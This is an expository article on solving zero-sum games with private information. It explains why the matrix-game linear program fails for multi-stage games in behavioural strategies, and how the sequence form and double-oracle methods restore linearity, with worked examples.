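# Zero-sum games with private information: why the linear program for matrix games fails stage by stage, and which solvers replace it

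## Zero-sum games, private information and the linear program for a payoff matrix

A zero-sum game is a contest between two players in which one gains whatever the other loses. Chess and two-player poker are examples, and so, roughly, is the contest between a smuggler who picks a route and a patrol that picks a place to wait. A single number, the payoff from player 2 to player 1, describes each outcome. Player 1, the maximiser, wants it to be high, and player 2, the minimiser, wants it to be low.

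If each player makes just one choice, a table can list the payoff for every pair of choices, and one linear program finds optimal play for either side. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and computers routinely solve very large ones. In poker, the players act over several rounds, each holds cards that the other cannot see, and a sensible bet in the last round depends on everything the bettor has seen and done since the first. Optimal strategies still exist for such games, but the table becomes far too large to write down. Applying the same linear program one round at a time also fails, because its assumptions about the payoff no longer hold.

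### The payoff matrix and its linear program

Write the table as a matrix $A$, with a row for each choice of the maximiser and a column for each choice of the minimiser, and let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff when row $i$ meets column $j$. The rows and columns are the players' pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, drawn before play; the opponent may know the odds but not the result of the draw. If the maximiser plays row $i$ with probability $x_i$ and the minimiser plays column $j$ with probability $y_j$, the expected payoff is

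$$f(x,y)=\sum_i\sum_j x_i\,a_{ij}\,y_j .$$

For example, in a lopsided version of matching pennies, player 1 hides a coin, heads or tails up. One stage later, player 2, who has not seen the coin, guesses which side is up. Player 1 gets 2 if both chose heads, 1 if both chose tails, and −1 if the guess is wrong. Because player 2 learns nothing before guessing, the delay makes no difference, and a 2×2 payoff matrix describes the whole game.

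| | Player 2 guesses heads | Player 2 guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides heads | 2 | −1 |
| Player 1 hides tails | −1 | 1 |

The maximin value of a game is the most that the maximiser can guarantee, and the minimax value is the least to which the minimiser can hold the maximiser. A guarantee cannot exceed a cap, so the maximin value is never the larger of the two. With pure strategies alone they can differ. Whichever side player 1 settles on, an opponent who knows it guesses the other, so player 1 can guarantee only −1. Player 2 can do no better than to guess tails and hold player 1 to 1. Lotteries close this gap. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that for every payoff matrix

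$$\max_x\min_y f(x,y)=\min_y\max_x f(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over mixed strategies. The common number is the value of the game. A maximin strategy and a minimax strategy are best replies to each other, as *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) notes, and so they form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

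The left-hand side of von Neumann's equation is a maximisation with a minimisation over infinitely many lotteries $y$ inside it, so it is not yet a linear program. Two facts eliminate the inner minimisation.

The minimiser's best reply can always be a single column. Once $x$ is fixed, the expected payoff is an average of the column payoffs $\sum_i x_i a_{ij}$, with the $y_j$ as weights, and an average never falls below the smallest of its terms. The maximiser therefore has finitely many replies to guard against. And each of these column payoffs is linear in $x$, so that "column $j$ pays at least $v$" is a linear constraint. Put together:

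$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij}\ge v\ \text{ for every column } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\quad x_i\ge 0 .$$

The variable $v$ is a lower bound on all the column payoffs. For a given $x$, the largest possible $v$ is the lowest of these payoffs, which is exactly what $x$ guarantees, and the program picks the $x$ that makes this guarantee largest. This formulation requires that some pure column is always a best reply, so that checking a finite list of columns is enough, and that each column's payoff is linear in $x$, so that the constraints are linear too.

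In the pennies game, let $p$ be the probability that player 1 hides heads. The constraint for a guess of heads is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1\ge v$, and the constraint for a guess of tails is $-p+(1-p)=1-2p\ge v$. The first bound rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the best $p$ is where they meet: $5p=2$, which gives $p=2/5$ and $v=1/5$. A fair coin would guarantee only 0, because player 2 would always guess tails. Player 1 should hide heads less often than tails, even though matched heads pay double, because player 2 would respond to more frequent heads by guessing tails.

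Player 2's program is to minimise $w$ subject to every row's expected payoff being at most $w$. The matrix is symmetric, so player 2 has the same solution as player 1, guessing heads with probability 2/5, with $w=1/5$. The two programs are duals, so their optimal values are equal by the strong duality theorem of linear programming. This proves von Neumann's theorem, as von Stengel shows in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022).

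The connection between linear programming and zero-sum games dates to October 1947, when George Dantzig described his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann. Von Neumann responded with an impromptu lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his minimax theorem for games. Textbooks often repeat this, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) calls the two theorems equivalent "in a very strong sense". Von Stengel objects that only one direction is easy, the derivation of the minimax theorem from duality. Solving games requires only this direction. Dantzig's standard proof of the converse needs an extra assumption, a gap that Ilan Adler closed only in 2013.

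### How little a value requires

A zero-sum game has a value under much weaker conditions than the linear program requires, and these conditions concern the shape of the payoff function.

The graph of a linear function is a straight line, or in two dimensions a flat sheet, possibly tilted. A function is bilinear if it is linear in each player's variables when the other's are held fixed. The expected payoff of a matrix game is bilinear, and for the pennies game it works out as

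$$f(p,q)=5\left(p-\tfrac25\right)\left(q-\tfrac25\right)+\tfrac15,$$

where $q$ is the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Picture a twisted sheet made of straight rods laid in two directions. Someone who walks across it along $p$ or along $q$ walks in a straight line, but the diagonal $p=q$ is a parabola. (The formula also gives away the solution: at $p=2/5$ the product vanishes, and player 1 gets 1/5 whatever player 2 does.)

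A function is concave if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes above the graph, and convex if the line never passes below it. The minimum of several linear functions is concave. Player 1's guarantee, the smaller of $3p-1$ and $1-2p$, is an example, rising in a straight line to a peak at $p = 2/5$ and then falling in another. A concave-convex function is concave in the maximiser's variables and convex in the minimiser's, when the other player's variables are held fixed. It is usually pictured as a riding saddle, which curves down at the sides and up at the front and rear. Bilinear functions are the limiting case in which both curves are straight lines.

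A continuous concave-convex function has a saddle point, or equilibrium, if each player's set of options is compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the whole segment between any two of its points). *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) gives a short proof for sets with non-empty interior. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) proves that the maximin and minimax values are equal under weaker conditions. Only one of the two convex sets has to be compact. The payoff has to be quasi-concave in the maximiser's variable, meaning that for every number $c$ the points where it reaches at least $c$ form a convex set, and quasi-convex in the minimiser's. A bell curve, for example, is quasi-concave but not concave. The payoff may also jump, as long as it takes the higher value at a jump in the maximiser's variable and the lower value at a jump in the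 minimiser's.

Sion gives an example to show that the condition on jumps cannot simply be dropped. Each player names a number from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the maximiser names less than 1/2 and the minimiser names 0, or if the maximiser names 1/2 or more and the minimiser names 1. Otherwise it is 1. The minimiser can answer any choice with a reply that yields 0, and the maximiser can answer any choice with one that yields 1, so the maximin value is 0 and the minimax value is 1. This happens even though the payoff is quasi-concave in the maximiser's number and quasi-convex in the minimiser's.

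The maximin and minimax values can also differ when the payoff is continuous but not concave in the maximiser's choice. Let the payoff be $(x-y)^2$, where the maximiser chooses $x$ and the minimiser chooses $y$, both again between 0 and 1. This is smooth and convex in $y$, as required, but it is also convex in $x$. A minimiser who knows $x$ can copy it and make the payoff 0, so the maximin value is 0. A maximiser who knows $y$ can choose the farther end of the interval and get at least 1/4, so the minimax value is 1/4, and the result depends on who commits first.

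Sion's theorem guarantees that a value exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it. When each player picks from a continuum, there is no finite matrix to use in a linear program, so computing the value requires some other structure. For polynomial payoffs, Pablo Parrilo found a method based on semidefinite programming, a broader kind of convex optimisation than linear programming, in which the unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. *Polynomial stochastic games via sum of squares optimization* (2008) extends his method to certain games that move between several states.

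### Hidden states and private histories

Games over several stages need a fuller description than a table. The standard model is the zero-sum partially observable stochastic game, or zero-sum POSG. In the version that Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) use in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, it has these components:

- a finite set of states $s$, which the players do not see, and a probability distribution $b_0$ over the initial state;
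- for each player, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations;
- transition probabilities $P(s',z^1,z^2\mid s,a^1,a^2)$ for the next state and the two observations, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward $r(s,a^1,a^2)$ that player 2 pays to player 1 at each stage;
- a horizon $H$, the number of stages, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

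At each stage, both players act simultaneously, the reward accrues, the state changes, and each player receives a private observation. The payoff is the expected discounted sum of the rewards. Some versions add observations that both players receive, such as the face-up cards in poker. A player learns its reward during play only if an observation reveals it.

Delage and colleagues write matching pennies in this form, with payoffs of 1 and −1. The lopsided version differs only in its rewards. The three states are an initial state, "heads hidden" and "tails hidden". Player 1's action at the first stage determines the state at the second, and player 2's action at the second stage is the guess. Player 2's action at the first stage and player 1's action at the second have no effect. The only possible observation is "nothing", and every reward at the first stage is zero.

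Since nobody sees the state, a player can act only on its private history, the list of its own past actions and observations. For player $i$ at stage $t$ this is

$$h^i_t=(a^i_0,z^i_1,\dots,a^i_{t-1},z^i_t).$$

A decision rule maps each private history a player could have at a given stage to probabilities over actions. A behavioural strategy is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage. In the pennies game, player 2's private history at the second stage contains one dummy action and one empty observation, so its decision rule there is determined by the single number $q$.

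Mixed strategies still make sense in this setting, as probability distributions over complete deterministic plans, each of which fixes an action for every private history. A player with a mixed strategy draws one plan before the game and follows it to the end, while a player with a behavioural strategy randomises separately at every move. The two kinds of strategy are equivalent for some players but not for others.

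### Kuhn's theorem

Suppose a player must name 0 or 1 twice in a row, and its mixed strategy draws "0 then 0" or "1 then 1" with equal probability. The player can reproduce this strategy with a separate toss at each move by naming 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each at the first move and repeating that choice at the second. This works because the player's private history at the second move contains its first choice. If the player forgets its first choice, it names 0 with probability $p$ at the first move and with probability $r$ at the second, whatever it named before. The two choices agree with probability $pr+(1-p)(1-r)$, which equals 1 only if $p$ and $r$ are both 1 or both 0. Separate tosses therefore cannot make a forgetful player's choices both unpredictable and always equal.

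Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it knew or did, then every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they produce the same probabilities over the course of play against any opponent. The behavioural strategy is built from conditional probabilities. At a private history $h$, consider the plans in the mixed strategy that agree with the player's own moves in $h$. The probability of playing action $a$ is the share of their total weight that belongs to plans choosing $a$ at $h$. If no plan agrees with $h$, any choice will do, because the player never reaches $h$. Conversely, a player can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all its random choices in advance, one for each private history.

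Kuhn also proved the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent. Foo and Schipper (2025) note in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks omit this converse. In a zero-sum POSG, each player's private history contains all of that player's actions and observations, so the game has perfect recall. In *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020) therefore apply Kuhn's theorem to any such game with a finite horizon.

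Kuhn stated his theorem for game trees, which game theorists call extensive-form games. Each node is a point in the game, each branch is a move by a player or by chance, and each leaf has a payoff. Nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart belong to one information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. A tree can represent simultaneous moves by having one player move first and hiding that move from the other. In the pennies game, player 1 moves at the root, player 2 moves at two nodes that share an information set, and the four leaves have payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1.

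Writing out every possible course of play turns a finite-horizon POSG into a tree of this kind. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) proved the converse for trees with perfect recall in which the players can keep track of time. Without those two conditions, the class of trees is slightly more general, but every game that people play in the real world meets both. Results about game trees therefore carry over to POSGs with little or no extra work.

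### A value without a small program

Every finite-horizon zero-sum POSG has a value because each player has finitely many deterministic plans. The whole game can therefore be written as a matrix game, with player 1's plans as rows, player 2's as columns and the expected payoff of each pair as entries, and von Neumann's theorem applies. By Kuhn's theorem, the players can also reach this value with behavioural strategies, as Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) note in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*.

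In principle, then, the linear program for a matrix solves every such game, but the matrix grows too quickly with the number of stages. If a player has two actions and two possible observations per stage, a deterministic plan has to name an action for each sequence of observations so far. Over three stages that means $1+2+4=7$ choices and $2^7=128$ plans. Over ten stages it means 1,023 choices and $2^{1023}$ plans, or about $10^{308}$. No computer can hold a matrix with that many rows. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* makes the same point about exponentially large games in general: the optimal mixed strategies are usually too large even to write down. It also shows that each player has a near-optimal strategy that picks at random from a short list of plans, with a length proportional to the logarithm of the number of plans open to the opponent,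 but that list still has to be found.

Some games with short descriptions have no efficient general solution method. In a Boolean game, each player sets the truth values of its own variables, and a logical formula decides who wins. The formula may be short, but the matrix has a row for each of the $2^k$ assignments to the row player's $k$ variables. Ianovski (2014), in *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete*, shows that deciding whether the value of such a game reaches a given number is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the length of the formula. No efficient general procedure can therefore turn these games into small linear programs, because those could be solved in polynomial time.

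Behavioural strategies describe play in a POSG with a manageable number of probabilities. The ten-stage player above needs 349,525, one for each private history. If the players act only once, for example after each receives a private card, the payoff is linear in each player's decision rule, so a linear program over decision rules solves the game without any list of plans. A second move breaks this linearity. The probability that a player takes one action and then another is the product of two of its own probabilities, and a payoff built from such products is in general neither concave nor convex in them.

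## Why payoffs are neither concave nor convex in behavioural strategies

If every decision rule in a zero-sum POSG is fixed except one player's rule for a single stage, the expected payoff is linear in that rule's probabilities, however many stages the game has. When the same player's rules for two stages vary together, the payoff is generally nonlinear, curving upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

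### One decision rule at a time

Buffet and colleagues prove the linearity by induction, working backwards from the last stage. They track the occupancy state $o_t(s,h^1,h^2)$, the probability distribution over hidden states and both players' private histories that the decision rules before stage $t$ induce. Write $\beta^i_t(a\mid h)$ for the probability with which player $i$ takes action $a$ at private history $h$ in stage $t$. The next occupancy state is

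$$o_{t+1}\big(s',(h^1,a^1,z^1),(h^2,a^2,z^2)\big)=\beta^1_t(a^1\mid h^1)\,\beta^2_t(a^2\mid h^2)\sum_s P(s',z^1,z^2\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,o_t(s,h^1,h^2),$$

and the expected reward at stage $t$ is

$$\sum_{s,h^1,h^2,a^1,a^2} o_t(s,h^1,h^2)\,\beta^1_t(a^1\mid h^1)\,\beta^2_t(a^2\mid h^2)\,r(s,a^1,a^2).$$

Each of the two players' rules and $o_t$ appears exactly once as a factor in both formulas, so both quantities are linear in any one of the three when the other two are fixed.

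Let $V_t$ be the expected payoff from stage $t$ onwards, which is the reward at stage $t$ plus $\gamma$ times $V_{t+1}$. At the last stage, $V_t$ is just the expected reward, so it is linear in each player's rule and in the occupancy state. For the induction step, suppose $V_{t+1}$ is linear in $o_{t+1}$ and in every later rule. The reward at stage $t$ and $o_{t+1}$ are both linear in player 1's rule for stage $t$, and $V_{t+1}$ is linear in $o_{t+1}$, so $V_t$ is linear in this rule. A rule for a later stage does not affect the reward at stage $t$, and $V_{t+1}$ is linear in it by assumption, so $V_t$ is too. $V_t$ is linear in $o_t$ for the same reasons, and the argument repeats back to stage 0.

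The formulas also show where linearity fails. Player 1's first rule multiplies the weights in $o_1$, its second rule multiplies them again on the way to $o_2$, and so on. The probability of a complete course of play is thus the product of the chance probabilities and both players' action probabilities along the way. For game trees with perfect recall, *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) describes this probability as a multilinear monomial, a product in which no variable appears more than once. No variable is squared because a player who remembers everything never faces the same private history twice in one play.

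The expected payoff is a weighted sum of products of action probabilities, one from each decision rule, so it is multilinear, meaning linear in each decision rule when the others are fixed. In a matrix game each player has only one decision rule, so the payoff is bilinear. Over $H$ stages each player has $H$ decision rules, and the payoff can include products of probabilities from the same player's rules.

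### The agreement example

A small game shows the effect. The maximiser names 0 or 1 twice, remembering its first choice. The minimiser names 0 or 1 once, and neither player sees the other's choices. The maximiser gets 1 if all three numbers agree and 0 otherwise.

Let $p$ be the probability that the maximiser names 1 first, and $q$ the probability that it names 1 again after a 1. Against an opponent who names 1, the expected payoff is $pq$, which is neither concave nor convex in $(p,q)$. Concavity requires the payoff at the midpoint between two strategies to be at least the average of their payoffs. The payoff is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, an average of 1/2, but only 1/4 at the midpoint $(1/2,1/2)$. Convexity requires the midpoint payoff to be at most the average, but the payoff is 0 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and 1/4 at their midpoint, which is again $(1/2,1/2)$.

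Like the payoff of the pennies game, $pq$ is linear in each variable separately. In the pennies game each player controls only one variable, so each faces a linear payoff. Here the maximiser controls both $p$ and $q$ and can change them together. Along $p=q$ the payoff is $p^2$, which is convex, and along $p+q=1$ it is $p(1-p)$, which is concave.

Buffet and colleagues say only that the payoff may fail to be convex or concave in a whole behavioural strategy. In fact, it is neither convex nor concave unless it is linear in the whole strategy. We can describe a strategy by independent probabilities if we leave out one action at each private history, since its probability follows from the rest. The payoff is linear in each of these probabilities separately, so its second derivative along each axis is zero. The sum of the second derivatives is the same for every full set of perpendicular directions,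 so it is always zero. If the payoff curves upward in one direction, it must therefore curve downward in another.

### Averaging strategies and averaging probabilities

Averaging the probabilities of two strategies differs from tossing a coin once to choose between them. The point $(0,0)$ stands for "always name 0" and $(1,1)$ for "always name 1". A player who chooses between these strategies with one fair coin toss names 1 twice half of the time. A player at their average, $(1/2,1/2)$, does so only a quarter of the time, because after a first 1 the player is as likely to switch as to repeat, although neither of the original strategies ever switches.

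Payoffs can be neither concave nor convex in behavioural strategies even without an opponent. Delage and colleagues give an example with a single walker who starts at 0, takes two steps of +1 or −1, and earns 1 for ending at +2 or −2. Always stepping up earns 1, and so does always stepping down, but the strategy halfway between them, which steps up or down with probability 1/2 each time, earns only 1/2, so the payoff is not concave. It is not convex either, because "up then down" and "down then up" both earn 0, while the strategy halfway between them again earns 1/2.

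The result of averaging probabilities also depends on instructions the player never uses. A strategy's probabilities at private histories it never reaches are arbitrary, as Kroer notes in *Lecture Note 6* (2022). In the agreement example, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ lead to the same play if the player does the same thing after a first 0, because a player with $p=0$ never uses $q$. Yet against an opponent who names 1, the midpoint between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gives a payoff of 1/4, while the midpoint between $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which is $(1/2,1)$, gives 1/2.

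The behavioural strategy that does match a fair coin toss between $(p_1,q_1)$ and $(p_2,q_2)$ is

$$p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2},\qquad q=\frac{p_1q_1+p_2q_2}{p_1+p_2}.$$

The probability $p$ of naming 1 first is the plain average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The probability $q$ of naming 1 again is the average of $q_1$ and $q_2$ weighted by $p_1$ and $p_2$, because a first 1 is evidence about which strategy the coin picked. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both zero, any $q$ will do. Multiplying the two expressions gives $pq=\tfrac12(p_1q_1+p_2q_2)$, which is the average of the two payoffs. This is Kuhn's construction from conditional probabilities, applied to two behavioural strategies instead of a set of deterministic plans. For "always 0" and "always 1" it gives $p=1/2$ and $q=1$, so a first 1 is always repeated, as is a first 0.

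With perfect recall, a player therefore loses nothing by using one behavioural strategy instead of a lottery over several, as *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* also notes. Algorithms that average strategies have to average them in this way. In fictitious play, for example, each player repeatedly plays a best reply to the opponent's average strategy so far. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) implement this in behavioural strategies so that it produces the same play as the version over complete plans. Their method has the same convergence guarantees as that version but needs linear instead of exponential time and memory.

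### The linear program in these variables

The linear program for a payoff matrix relies on pure best replies and linear payoffs. With behavioural strategies, there is still a pure best reply to any known strategy. The payoff from a behavioural reply is linear in its rule for the first stage, so some deterministic rule does at least as well there. Replacing the rule at each stage in turn, from first to last, gives a deterministic plan at least as good as the original reply.

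The linear payoff is what goes missing. Let $q'$ be the probability that the maximiser names 0 again after a 0. To guarantee $v$ in the agreement example, the maximiser has to satisfy

$$pq\ge v\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)\,q'\ge v,$$

and neither constraint is linear. The set of strategies isn't to blame. As Farina observes in *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces* (2021), the behavioural strategies form a convex set, because they consist of one ordinary probability distribution per decision point. Farina and Kroer both switch to realisation weights, the products of a player's own action probabilities along a sequence of its moves, which make the payoff linear in each player's variables again.

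Sion's minimax theorem doesn't apply in these variables, even though it requires only quasi-concavity in the maximiser's variables. The product $pq$ on its own is quasi-concave, because for any positive $c$ the points of the unit square with $pq\ge c$ lie on one side of a hyperbola and form a convex set. But the minimiser may also randomise, and against a fair coin the payoff is $\tfrac12\big(pq+(1-p)q'\big)$. "Always 0" and "always 1" each give a payoff of 1/2, but their midpoint, the strategy with all three probabilities at 1/2, gives only 1/4. The set of strategies with a payoff of at least 1/2 therefore isn't convex, so the payoff isn't quasi-concave.

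### Where local search stalls

Local search improves a strategy by small steps, for example by following the gradient of the payoff. If the payoff is concave, a point that no small step improves is a global maximum. The gradient of $pq$ is $(q,p)$, which vanishes at $(0,0)$, although the payoff there is 0 and the best possible is 1. Changing only $p$ or only $q$ from that point has no effect on the payoff.

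The same thing happens if the maximiser tries to improve its guarantee, the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)q'$. "Always name 0" guarantees 0, since the minimiser can name 1. Changing only the first-stage rule does not raise this guarantee, because the maximiser would still follow a 1 with a 0, and changing only the second-stage rule does not either, because the maximiser never names 1 first. An algorithm that revises one stage at a time stops here, although the maximiser could guarantee 1/2 by changing both rules together.

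In this game, a gradient method that starts slightly off the bad point moves away from it, though slowly at first. At $p=q=0.01$, for example, the gradient is small but points towards $(1,1)$. With a small change to the payoffs, the method gets stuck near the bad point. Suppose the maximiser loses 1 by naming 1 and then 0. Against an opponent who names 1, the payoff becomes $p(2q-1)$. Every strategy near $(0,0)$ now has a payoff of at most 0, because a player who is likely to switch after a first 1 does better to avoid naming 1 first. The gradient therefore lowers $p$ to zero, after which $q$ no longer increases, even though $(1,1)$ still has a payoff of 1.

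A strategy can be a local maximum without being optimal only if it rules out some of the player's own private histories. To see why, suppose a player with a strategy that isn't optimal tosses a coin before the game and switches to an optimal strategy with small probability $\varepsilon$. This mixture has a strictly better guarantee. Its behavioural equivalent is close to the original strategy at every private history the original can reach, so if the original can reach all of them, a small step improves the guarantee. At a history the original never reaches, the equivalent uses the optimal strategy's probabilities, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In the example, mixing a little of $(1,1)$ into $(0,0)$ gives $p=\varepsilon$ and $q=1$, so $q$ jumps from 0 to 1.

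Gradient methods therefore have limited guarantees. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) follows the gradient of a player's payoff against a best-responding opponent. For Markov games and perfect-information games with cycles, its analysis guarantees only a local maximum of the worst-case payoff, which need not be an equilibrium. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method playing against itself can converge in zero-sum games with hidden information. The limit is an equilibrium of a regularised game, which adds an extra term to the payoff, and the guarantee covers the best strategy pair found along the way, not necessarily the last.

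### The value survives

The lack of concavity makes a solution harder to find, but the game still has a value because the payoff is bilinear in mixed strategies.

In the agreement example the maximiser has four plans that differ in actual play.

| | Minimiser names 0 | Minimiser names 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 |

The maximiser can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the first and last rows. The minimiser can hold the maximiser to 1/2 by also tossing a fair coin, so the value of the game is 1/2. The maximiser's coin toss is the behavioural strategy with $p=1/2$ and $q=q'=1$, which makes both $pq$ and $(1-p)q'$ equal to 1/2.

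## Solving the whole game: the sequence form, double oracle and regret minimisation

Linear programming can solve a multi-stage game if it handles all the stages at once and uses different variables. In the agreement example, the payoff depends on the maximiser's probabilities only through the products $pq$ and $(1-p)q'$, so using these products as the variables makes it linear again.

### From action probabilities to realisation weights

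The maximiser's realisation weights are $x_1$, the probability that it names 1 first; $x_{11}=pq$, the probability that it names 1 twice; $x_{00}=(1-p)q'$, the probability that it names 0 twice; and so on. If the minimiser names 0 with probability $y_0$ and 1 with probability $y_1$, the expected payoff is $x_{00}y_0+x_{11}y_1$, which is bilinear.

Not every list of six numbers describes a strategy. The weights have to be non-negative and satisfy

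$$x_0+x_1=1,\qquad x_{00}+x_{01}=x_0,\qquad x_{10}+x_{11}=x_1 .$$

These are flow constraints, like those on a litre of water that splits at every choice, with as much flowing out of each junction as flowed in. Any non-negative solution corresponds to a strategy, because ratios of its entries give the action probabilities. For example, $q=x_{11}/x_1$ (if $x_1=0$, any $q$ will do).

In a zero-sum POSG, let $x(h,a)$ be the weight of the sequence that leads to private history $h$ and ends with action $a$. For each private history after the first stage,

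$$\sum_a x(h,a)=x(h^-,a^-),$$

where $h^-$ is the private history one stage earlier and $a^-$ is the action the player took there. At the first stage the sum is 1. The weight doesn't divide between observations. If a move has weight 0.3 and either of two signals can follow it, the player distributes 0.3 among its actions after the first signal and another 0.3 after the second, because the player does not choose the signal.

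The probability of a complete course of play is now the product of the two players' sequence weights and the probability of the chance events. Kovařík and colleagues use this to write a payoff matrix for POSGs, with sequences instead of complete plans as its rows and columns. The entry $A_{uw}$ is the sum of payoff times chance probability over all courses of play in which the players' sequences are $u$ and $w$. The expected payoff is then $\sum_{u,w}x_uA_{uw}y_w$, the same bilinear expression as in a matrix game, but the weights must satisfy flow constraints instead of adding up to 1.

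Averaging these weights for two strategies gives the same play as tossing a coin to choose between them. Halfway between "always name 0" and "always name 1", both $x_{00}$ and $x_{11}$ are 1/2, and the weights for switching stay at zero. Local search also no longer stalls at "always name 0", because shifting a small weight $\varepsilon$ from $x_0$ and $x_{00}$ to $x_1$ and $x_{11}$ raises the maximiser's guarantee from 0 to $\varepsilon$. In action probabilities, the same change would make $q$ jump from 0 to 1.

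### The linear program for a whole game

The linear program for a payoff matrix has one constraint for each pure strategy of the minimiser, which is far too many when a pure strategy is a complete plan for several stages. Von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, uses duality to avoid listing them. For a fixed $x$, the minimiser's best reply solves a linear program of its own: minimise a linear function of $y$ under the minimiser's flow constraints. By strong duality, a certain maximisation problem has the same optimal value. It has one variable $v(h)$ for each of the minimiser's private histories, and $x$ enters its constraints linearly. The maximiser wants to choose the $x$ that makes this maximum as large as possible, and a maximum of maxima is a single maximisation. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form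 Games with Imperfect Information*, write out the constraints one sequence at a time. For a POSG, the program is

$$\text{maximise } v(h_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(h)\le\sum_u x_uA_{u,(h,b)}+\sum_{h'}v(h')\ \text{ for every } h \text{ and } b,$$

together with the flow constraints on $x$ and $x\ge 0$. Here $h_0$ is the minimiser's empty private history at the start, $b$ is an action at $h$, and $h'$ runs over the private histories that can come directly after $b$.

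In effect, $v(h)$ is the lowest payoff the minimiser can achieve from $h$, weighted by the probability that chance and the maximiser's strategy allow play to reach $h$. Each constraint limits $v(h)$ to what one action would yield if the minimiser played optimally afterwards, so together the constraints amount to backward induction for the minimiser.

The minimiser in the agreement example has one private history and two actions. The program is therefore to maximise $v$ subject to

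$$v\le x_{00},\qquad v\le x_{11},$$

and the three flow equations. These are the constraints $(1-p)q'\ge v$ and $pq\ge v$ with the products renamed. Since $x_{00}\le x_0$ and $x_{11}\le x_1$, the two weights add up to at most 1, and the smaller one cannot exceed 1/2. Setting $x_0=x_1=x_{00}=x_{11}=1/2$ achieves this bound. The value is therefore 1/2, and division gives $p=1/2$ and $q=q'=1$, in agreement with the table of complete plans.

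I. V. Romanovskii published this reduction in 1962, but English-speaking researchers long overlooked it. In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a version that used flow constraints for one player and complete plans for the other. This version could have exponentially many constraints, but their algorithm generated them only as needed. In *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996), von Stengel used sequences for both players and named the representation the sequence form.

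The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the size of the game tree. Kuhn's simplified poker game has 13 information sets with two moves each, and therefore $2^{13}=8192$ pure strategies, as von Stengel notes, but only 26 non-empty sequences. The ten-stage player with about $10^{308}$ complete plans has only 699,050 weights to choose, two for each private history. Plans that differ only at histories their own earlier moves rule out can be merged, but von Stengel gives a family of trees in which the number of merged plans still grows exponentially with the square root of the number of nodes.

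The sequence form requires perfect recall, which ensures that only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each private history. Each flow equation therefore has a definite right-hand side.

A solution of the program guarantees the value of the game, but it may not fully exploit an opponent's mistakes, because optimal opponents never reach the private histories that reveal those mistakes. A proper equilibrium is a stricter solution in which all players make occasional mistakes, and worse mistakes are much rarer than smaller ones. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adapts the sequence form to this concept. Its constraints on the probabilities at one private history involve all $m!$ rankings of the $m$ actions there, but $m^2$ extra variables express the same constraints. For ten actions, that is 100 variables instead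 of 3,628,800 rankings.

Two other recent papers use realisation weights for games that need not be zero-sum. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) and *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) present methods that start from an easier problem with a known solution and follow the solution while gradually changing that problem into the original game. Because these methods use the sequence form, they don't have to convert the game tree into a table of complete plans.

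### Double oracle: growing the program as needed

A program of linear size can still be too large for a computer's memory. But optimal play often uses only a small share of the sequences, and finding a best reply to a known strategy is much easier than solving the game. Double-oracle methods therefore start by solving a restricted game in which each player may use only a few options. They then search the full game for each player's best reply to the opponent's solution, add these replies to the restricted game, and repeat. When neither player can gain by using options outside the restricted game, its solution is also an equilibrium of the full game.

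Suppose that in the agreement example the maximiser can at first only name 0 twice, and the minimiser can only name 0. The restricted game is worth 1. The minimiser's best reply in the full game is to name 1, so the method adds that option, and the value of the restricted game falls to 0. The maximiser's best reply is now to name 1 twice. With the sequences "1" and "1, then 1" added, the restricted program has value 1/2, and neither player has a better reply in the full game. The method stops without adding "0, then 1" or "1, then 0".

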